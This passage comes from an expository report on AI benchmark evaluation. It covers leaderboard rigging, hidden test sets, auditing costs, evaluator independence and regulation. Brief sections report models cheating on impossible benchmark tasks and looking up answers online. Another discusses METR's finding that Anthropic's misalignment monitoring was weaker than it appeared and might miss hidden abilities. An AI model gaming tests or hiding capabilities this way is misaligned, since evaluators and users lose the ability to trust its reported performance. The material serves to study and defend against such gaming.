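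These figures depend heavily on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues assume here that the developer knows every task and starts with beliefs that match society's needs. The figures also require it to hold those beliefs firmly, because the $|F|$ in the denominator is the weight of its first guess, measured in observed tasks. In the paper's theorem, the weights of that guess add up to 1. This would replace $|F|$ with 1 and make the limit useless after a single task, so the formula seems to need weights that add up to $|F|$. A developer that is less sure of its first guess will learn the evaluator's habits faster.

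The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit. Truong and colleagues ran a simulation based on the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator tasks that covered only four. Without correction, the loss grew with the number of tasks per round but stayed well under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after 200 rounds of 32 tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among the skills, which may not describe real companies well.

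An evaluator can also limit the damage by finding its own blind spots, for instance through audits or user complaints, and adding tasks that cover them. Merely replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't have this effect. If the evaluator shifts a share $\rho$ of its test toward such gaps each round, Truong and colleagues suggest drawing

$$k^* = \frac{s\,\rho|F|}{\sqrt{\rho|F|} - s}$$

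tasks. For 1,000 tasks, $\rho = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$, this comes to two tasks per round, with a standard error of 14 points. Few leaderboards would accept that. The formula adds variance and misalignment as if they were equally costly, which is an arbitrary choice, so the direction of the result is more useful than the number. An evaluator that corrects its test faster can afford to reveal more of it. Many benchmarks do the opposite, publishing every task and rarely changing any. Correction can also be slow work. HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

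### How the scores are combined

Leaderboards often combine many datasets into one ranking, and a developer may be able to reach the top by training on only some of them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare this to rigging an election, with datasets as voters and models as candidates. Training on a dataset amounts to bribing a voter to put one model first. They calculate the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

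Under a plain average, the developer should pick the datasets with the most room for improvement. If there are $m$ datasets and the model's average is $\Delta$ below the leader's, the developer needs to pick enough datasets for the gains to add up to $m\Delta$. *Mean win rate* is instead the share of models, including itself, that a model equals or beats on each dataset, averaged over all the datasets.

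Suppose five models are tested on ten datasets. One model comes last on all ten, averages 6 points less than the leader, and scores 40% on one of them. Training on that dataset could add 60 points to its score there and 6 points to its average, enough to tie with the leader. Under mean win rate, the same training only lets the model beat the other four on one dataset out of ten. If the leader is first on every dataset, the model has to train on eight of them to tie.

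Gordienko and colleagues applied several rules to 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They treated each model in turn as the one a developer wanted to promote. The table shows the median number of datasets needed. Under pairwise majority, a model ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well on half or more of the datasets.

| Rule | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
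|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These medians describe typical models, many of which rank far below first place. Models near the top matter more because their developers have the most realistic chance of winning. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five datasets or fewer could put 0.98% of the models in first place under the plain average, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Mean win rate still looks better than the plain average, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and pairwise majority now looks best.

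The calculation assumes that a model scores 100% on every dataset it trains on and that its other scores stay the same. Real cheating works less well. Inria's deliberately contaminated model, for example, reached only 62.1% on MMLU. Developers would therefore probably need more datasets than the table shows, unless training on one dataset also raised scores on others. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of datasets under mean win rate is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast in every case. However, ordinary optimisation software solved the cases they studied, so this offers little protection in practice.

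Mean win rate ignores the size of differences, so beating another model by 1 point counts as much as beating it by 40. A model's position also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. HELM started with win rates but used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason and partly because small changes in a score could affect win rates too much.

Developers could exploit this dependence on other entries. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines rankings based on people's votes between pairs of models. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model lifted another model from 19th place to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical. Head-to-head rankings might also push developers toward building the same abilities, but *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that some have kept distinct strengths even as the top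 of the ranking has become more crowded.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyses a rule for companies that enter many versions of a model. The company must rank its own versions, and no version can score higher than one ranked above it. A company with ten equally good versions then gains nothing from a lucky score for any version except the one it ranked first. However, the company may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose its best model can't win the overall leaderboard, but its second-best could win a separate leaderboard for open models. A bad score for the best model would pull down the second-best model's score, so the company may prefer to rank the second-best first. The paper therefore also considers a variant of the rule that ignores the company's ranking once there are enough votes to order the models confidently.

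### Making extra practice unprofitable

Evaluators can also reduce the reward for cramming without hiding anything, by giving every model the same practice before the test. Earlier studies used this method to correct existing rankings. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) ask how developers would behave if they knew in advance that it would be used.

They use a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The evaluator first announces how much practice $\Delta$ every model will get. Each developer then chooses an amount of extra practice $e_i$, and its payoff is

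$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i),$$

where $R$ is the reward for its place on the leaderboard and $c$ is the cost of the extra practice. A model's score rises with its underlying ability and with its total practice, $\Delta + e_i$, but each additional unit of practice helps less than the one before.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own. Chen and colleagues prove that if this game has one, no developer does any extra practice and the models rank in order of ability. An equilibrium exists only if, for every place $r$ below the first,

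$$c(e_r) \geq R_{r-1} - R_r,$$

where $e_r$ is the extra practice that the model in place $r$ would need to pass the one above it. The ranking therefore reflects ability when passing a neighbour costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. Rewards that go only to the winner make this harder to achieve at the top, and so do crowded leaderboards where a small gain changes the order.

If overtaking a rival takes too little extra practice, the competition never settles. Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, and the weaker of two developers can take it by spending 4 on practice. When neither is practising, the weaker one starts and takes first place. The stronger one then practises enough to put first place out of reach, so the weaker one stops. The stronger one no longer needs its extra practice and stops too, which lets the weaker one overtake again. The two-company game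 described earlier settled with both companies tuning, because each gained from tuning whatever its rival did. Here, a developer gains from extra practice only if that practice changes its rank.

When all models have had the same practice on a test's task, a lower-ranked model needs more extra training to overtake a higher-ranked one, because scores flatten as practice continues. Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared practice, one model could pass the next larger one after 18 extra training steps of eight examples each. Once every model had trained for 3,000 steps, they estimate that changing the order would take at least 384,668 more. This estimate is rough because it extends the fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps of data.

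The theory also leaves out noise in the scores and assumes that developers know one another's abilities exactly. Its evidence comes from a single family of fairly small models. The evaluator also needs access to every model's parameters, as with any method that prepares models equally.

### Who checks a secret test

Outsiders found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. They can't do this for a hidden test such as FrontierMath, which also had many faulty problems. Epoch AI, which maintains the test, eventually released a corrected version, but until then everyone else had to rely on scores from the faulty one.

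Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that a company running a private benchmark may sell access or advice to the developers it tests. Esposito and Zhang add that developers have more reason to influence a benchmark's design as more money or regulation depends on the score. A benchmark's designers could favour a company by choosing items that suit its strengths, without altering any results.

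ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies and tries to earn trust through published rules. It names its donors, gives them no access to hidden tasks, and excludes staff and board members from decisions about companies in which they have an interest. Three outside academics review its methods, though not every result. Outsiders can check at least some of its conduct against these rules. Its policy limits the cost of a test run on semi-private tasks to $10,000, but it reports spending about $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra on such tasks. There may be a good reason, but the policy mentions no exceptions.

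Truong, Wang and colleagues propose that benchmark makers keep the questions and answers private but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board, which owns the American university entrance exam the SAT, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST likewise tests face recognition systems on images that it withholds from the systems' developers, often even after the test, and publishes detailed results. By contrast, Scale AI reveals only broad categories for the private tests on its SEAL leaderboards.

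The proposal is unclear about whether the scoring rule should be public. Truong, Wang and colleagues count the method of combining scores as private content, but elsewhere they say scoring criteria should be public. Publishing the rule seems better for a leaderboard, because outsiders can then work out how easily someone could rig it, as Gordienko and colleagues did. The drawback is that developers learn which results count most, and the economic research on random weights suggests that some uncertainty about this can be useful.

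A public design doesn't show whether the hidden answers are right. A benchmark maker could let one outside specialist confidentially check a random sample, so that only one more person sees those items. If a sample of 60 contains no faults, the specialist can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the items are faulty. The maker can also publish items when it retires them. Anyone can then check the old scores, but only after people have relied on those scores.

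## What rigorous evaluation requires and what it costs

A specialist can check whether a sample of hidden answers is right, but a claim based on the score may still be wrong. Suppose a company advertises that its model "can fix ordinary bugs without supervision". A high score on SWE-bench Verified would be weak support, because the benchmark covers only 12 Python projects, all the repairs are public, and many of the tests are faulty. A better test would be designed around the company's claim.

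### Testing one claim

The advertisement is too vague to refute, so the evaluator and the company first have to agree on what would count against it. They might agree that the model, given a bug report and the project's code, must write a repair that the project's maintainers accept without changes in at least 90% of cases. Serious damage, such as deleted data, must occur in fewer than 1% of cases. Since nobody is supervising, the model gets one attempt per bug.

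These thresholds determine how many bugs the test needs. If maintainers accept 94% of the repairs in a test with 100 bugs, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 89%, which is too low to confirm the claim. With 300 bugs, it extends down only to 91%, which is high enough. The limit on damage requires about the same number. If the true rate of damage were 1%, the chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts would be $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at 299 attempts.

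The bugs should come from the kind of work the claim describes. An evaluator could ask 30 companies for a list of every bug they fixed in the past three months and draw ten at random from each list, in any programming language. SWE-bench kept only repairs that came with tests, and those may be tidier than most. Bugs from the same company tend to resemble one another, though, so 300 bugs chosen this way are less informative than 300 unrelated ones. If each company supplies $m$ bugs and results within a company have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ bugs are worth about

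$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.05$, the 300 bugs are worth 207. Taking five bugs from each of 60 companies would raise that to 250.

Next, experts check each item, and the most thorough check is to solve it. An engineer who hasn't seen the original fix gets the same report and code as the model and writes a new one. If the tests reject a fix that the maintainers would accept, the tests are too strict. The engineers' results also provide a human baseline for the 90% threshold. If maintainers accept only 85% of the engineers' fixes, a model that reaches 84% misses the threshold but may be about as good as the people who now do the work.

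The experts shouldn't discard every vague bug report, because real reports are often vague and a benchmark without them would be easier than the job. A vague report is a fair item if maintainers judge the result sensibly, but not if hidden tests accept only one interpretation of it.

Before the real runs, the evaluator should try to cheat, perhaps using the BenchJack checklist. An empty patch should fail, and so should one that removes the faulty feature. It also helps to include a few bugs that are impossible to fix, since a model can pass those tests only by cheating. NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. It also reports that Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking one website, Hugging Face, lowered their performance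 by about 15%.

The evaluator then writes down the harness, the time limit, the rules for excluding a run and the calculation that will decide the result, and deposits this plan where nobody can quietly change it. The plan should also set the number of bugs. If the model's true rate is 90%, and the evaluator checks the results after every 20% of the bugs and stops as soon as they differ significantly from 90%, the evaluator will report a difference that doesn't exist about 14% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

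Running a model on each bug several times shows whether it keeps failing on the same bugs or fails at random. If it keeps failing on the same kinds of bugs, a company can give those to a person.

People also need to read the records of some runs, including successful ones, because a model may pass by copying a fix from a later version of the project or fail through an error in the harness.

Repeated runs on items of unequal difficulty make the uncertainty harder to calculate. In its report AI 800-3, NIST presents a statistical method for this, the generalised linear mixed model. A simple version is

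$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2),$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ solves item $i$, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the item's difficulty. The last part treats the items as a random sample from a larger supply, so the result applies to similar items as well as those in the test. NIST tried the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

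The last step is to compare the score with what happens outside the test, though this check has the drawback of coming after release. A repair that looks good to a maintainer may cause trouble a month later. If maintainers accept 94% of the repairs but later undo 8% of those, only about 86% have lasted. Experience after release can also increase confidence in a favourable result. In March 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

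### The bill

Checking benchmark items takes a lot of labour. In its published audits, OpenAI had at least three engineers review each item it checked by hand, and in one audit at least six. Its July audit of SWE-Bench Pro took 1,430 reviews.

The table estimates the cost of the bug test. It uses the $250 an hour from Heiner's earlier estimate for expert-written tasks, and the $3.53 per task that Claude Fable 5.1 cost on CursorBench. The hours are guesses. If 30% of candidate bugs are unusable, about the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the evaluator has to check 430 to get 300.

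| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check 430 candidate bugs | Five engineers, one hour each | $537,500 |
| Solve the 300 usable bugs | One engineer, four hours each | $300,000 |
| Run the model | Five runs per bug | $5,295 |
| Judge one repair per bug and read the record of that run | One hour each | $75,000 |
| Total | | $917,795 |

Nearly all of this total pays for experts' time, and less than 1% pays for computing. Computing can cost far more in other evaluations. ARC Prize, for example, spent between $17,000 and $50,000 on each of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Writing 300 tasks from scratch at $15,000 each would cost $4.5 million. Testing a second model on the same bugs would add only about $80,000.

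The prices also affect how often to run each bug. For a given budget, the score is most precise with about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{run}}} \cdot \frac{W}{B}}$$

runs per bug, where $c_{\text{item}}$ and $c_{\text{run}}$ are the costs of preparing a bug and of running it once, $W$ is the variance between runs of the same bug, and $B$ is the variance between bugs. Preparing a bug costs about $2,800 in this example. If $B$ is twice $W$ and a program grades the runs, about 20 runs per bug are worthwhile. If an engineer spends an hour on every run, the best number falls to two.

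### Letting models do the auditing

Experts' time would cost less if models could do some of the checking. OpenAI's July audit is useful evidence on whether they can, because agents and engineers examined the same tasks. OpenAI reports that when the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task was never "not broken", so the automatic filter seems to have raised few completely false alarms.

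The 74% figure shouldn't be read as the agents' accuracy. It concerns the type of fault, and the engineers often chose several types for one task, which makes an overlap more likely. The engineers also saw the automated analysis before assigning their final labels, so the agents may have influenced them.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the overlap is no evidence about faults the filter missed in the 445 tasks it passed. An auditor could estimate how many of those are broken by having people check a random sample of them, as with a hidden test. If they found no faults in a sample of 60, that would suggest that no more than about 22 of the 445 were broken.

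The bug test could use the same approach. If agents flagged 39% of the candidates, as OpenAI's filter did, five engineers would review each of the 168 flagged bugs and each of 60 sampled from the rest. That would reduce the cost from $537,500 to $285,000, not counting the cost of running the agents, though people would still do most of the paid work.

Models that audit tests may also lack independence. A model that checks a test may share the misunderstandings of the models that take it, especially if the same company built them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well notice a gap in an argument, but this reviewer is not fully independent because Anthropic trained it.

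### Publishing the audit with the score

An audit doesn't help people who never hear about it. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that OpenAI no longer endorses the benchmark. He proposes that scores be published under the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would publish a score for that part too.

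The trail for the bug test might show that engineers examined 430 bugs and removed 130, that the companies had never published the code, and that maintainers accepted 94% of the repairs (range 91% to 97%). It might also show that they accepted 95% of repairs to the bugs all five reviewers considered sound.

Most of this takes little effort once someone has done the audit. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its labels for each task. With those labels, anyone who had a model's per-task results could drop the broken tasks and recalculate its score. With only the totals, they can work out no more than rough limits, such as the minimum number of broken tasks the leading model must have passed.

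Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, where it would be harder to enforce because outsiders couldn't tell whether a careful review described by a company had taken place. But the company would have to make specific statements that an employee or a later auditor could contradict. Publishing only a number labelled "internal" gives them less to contradict.

### Official guidance

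Governments have begun to write down good practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The agency published a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers NIST findings on the reliability of AI agents, which matters a good deal when a model works without supervision.

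In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, released its own best-practice document. NAAIMES (2026) deliberately leaves out some of the hardest questions, including how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. For those, it refers readers to NIST's draft and a protocol from METR, among others.

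An evaluator who followed the NAAIMES document could run an existing benchmark competently and still choose one that doesn't support the claim. The document leaves to others several of the most expensive steps in the bug test, such as drawing a fair sample and having engineers solve it.

### Evaluators without a stake in the result

A company that tests its own model has an obvious interest in the outcome. Government institutes, non-profits and paid auditors have less of an interest, but they all depend on developers in some way.

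NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but it may still have to send its questions to the developer's servers. It can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission or under a law that grants access.

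Paid auditors can hire the staff that a large evaluation requires, but a company that chooses its own auditor can switch to a more agreeable one the next year. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the company needs it to grant access to unreleased models and internal records.

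METR's work on Anthropic's models shows how much the terms of access can vary within a few months:

| METR's publication in 2026 | Evidence METR received | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could edit METR's draft, subject to METR's approval |
| October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
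| November, on automated research | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Could redact private information, and did |

In September, METR worked without pay and ran a few tests of its own, but it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic. Reviewers who work this way can find contradictions in what the company provides, but they are unlikely to find a problem that the company has missed or left out.

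The October review is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. The argument was a chain of claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, and that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence in Anthropic's report supported each claim, but they lacked the wider access needed to check that evidence.

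Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

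The public therefore learned something from the review that it couldn't have learned from Anthropic's published report. But someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of the findings. If the models' limited abilities are the main reason for thinking the risk is low, that conclusion may not hold for the next model.

By then, Anthropic had given six METR evaluators broader access, comparable to an employee's, and could not veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The first results show that a reviewer free to publish its conclusions may still be unable to publish the reasons for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could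 help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

METR depends on Anthropic for access but has still criticised the company. In May 2026, METR said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR got more access after the May criticism, which is encouraging, but another company might treat a critic differently.

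### What the law requires

No law requires the bug test. The new laws on advanced AI mostly concern catastrophic risks. The American ones require companies to publish what they do but don't set a standard for how well they test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

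Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only confirm that a company followed its own framework, they could approve a company whose tests are worthless.

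The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the quality of evaluations. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must document attempts to make them misbehave. Companies can also sign a code of practice to help show compliance, which calls for reproducible evaluations and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators. But the Act can't create the protocols it requires, and NIST's description of the field suggests that they are still at an early stage.

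### Cost, delay and outdated tests

Few buyers could justify paying for the bug test on their own. Suppose a software company thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is false, and would lose $5 million by relying on the model if it is. A test that exposes a false claim 80% of the time is worth $800,000 to that company, but costs about $918,000. If two such companies split the bill, each would pay about $459,000 and come out ahead. The objection about cost is therefore partly a problem of getting the buyers who would benefit to pay for the test together.

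Delay is a more serious problem for rigorous tests. METR published its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks apart, so an evaluation that took six months would describe a model the company had already replaced. But most of the work doesn't have to wait for the model. In the bug test, preparing the items accounts for 91% of the cost, and an evaluator could do that early if the items stayed secret. The comparison with later outcomes does take months, but a company could publish a provisional result at launch and correct it when those outcomes are known.

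Tests can also be too easy by the time they are ready. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this conclusion partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

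How much it matters that a test is too easy depends on the claim it is used to support. If two models each fix 97% of a fair sample of ordinary bugs, the test has become useless for ranking them, but the result is good evidence that both can fix ordinary bugs. An easy test does far more harm when someone uses it to show that a model *can't* do something dangerous, because a model that solves every task gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires.

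Expensive standards would also favour rich institutions. A university group can't spend $900,000 on one claim, and if journals or leaderboards demanded five reviewers per item, many useful small benchmarks would disappear. Ganhotra's proposal is easier for small teams to follow because they would have to report their checks but not do a set number of them. A group that could afford only one reviewer per item would record that in the audit trail, and readers could decide how much to trust the score.
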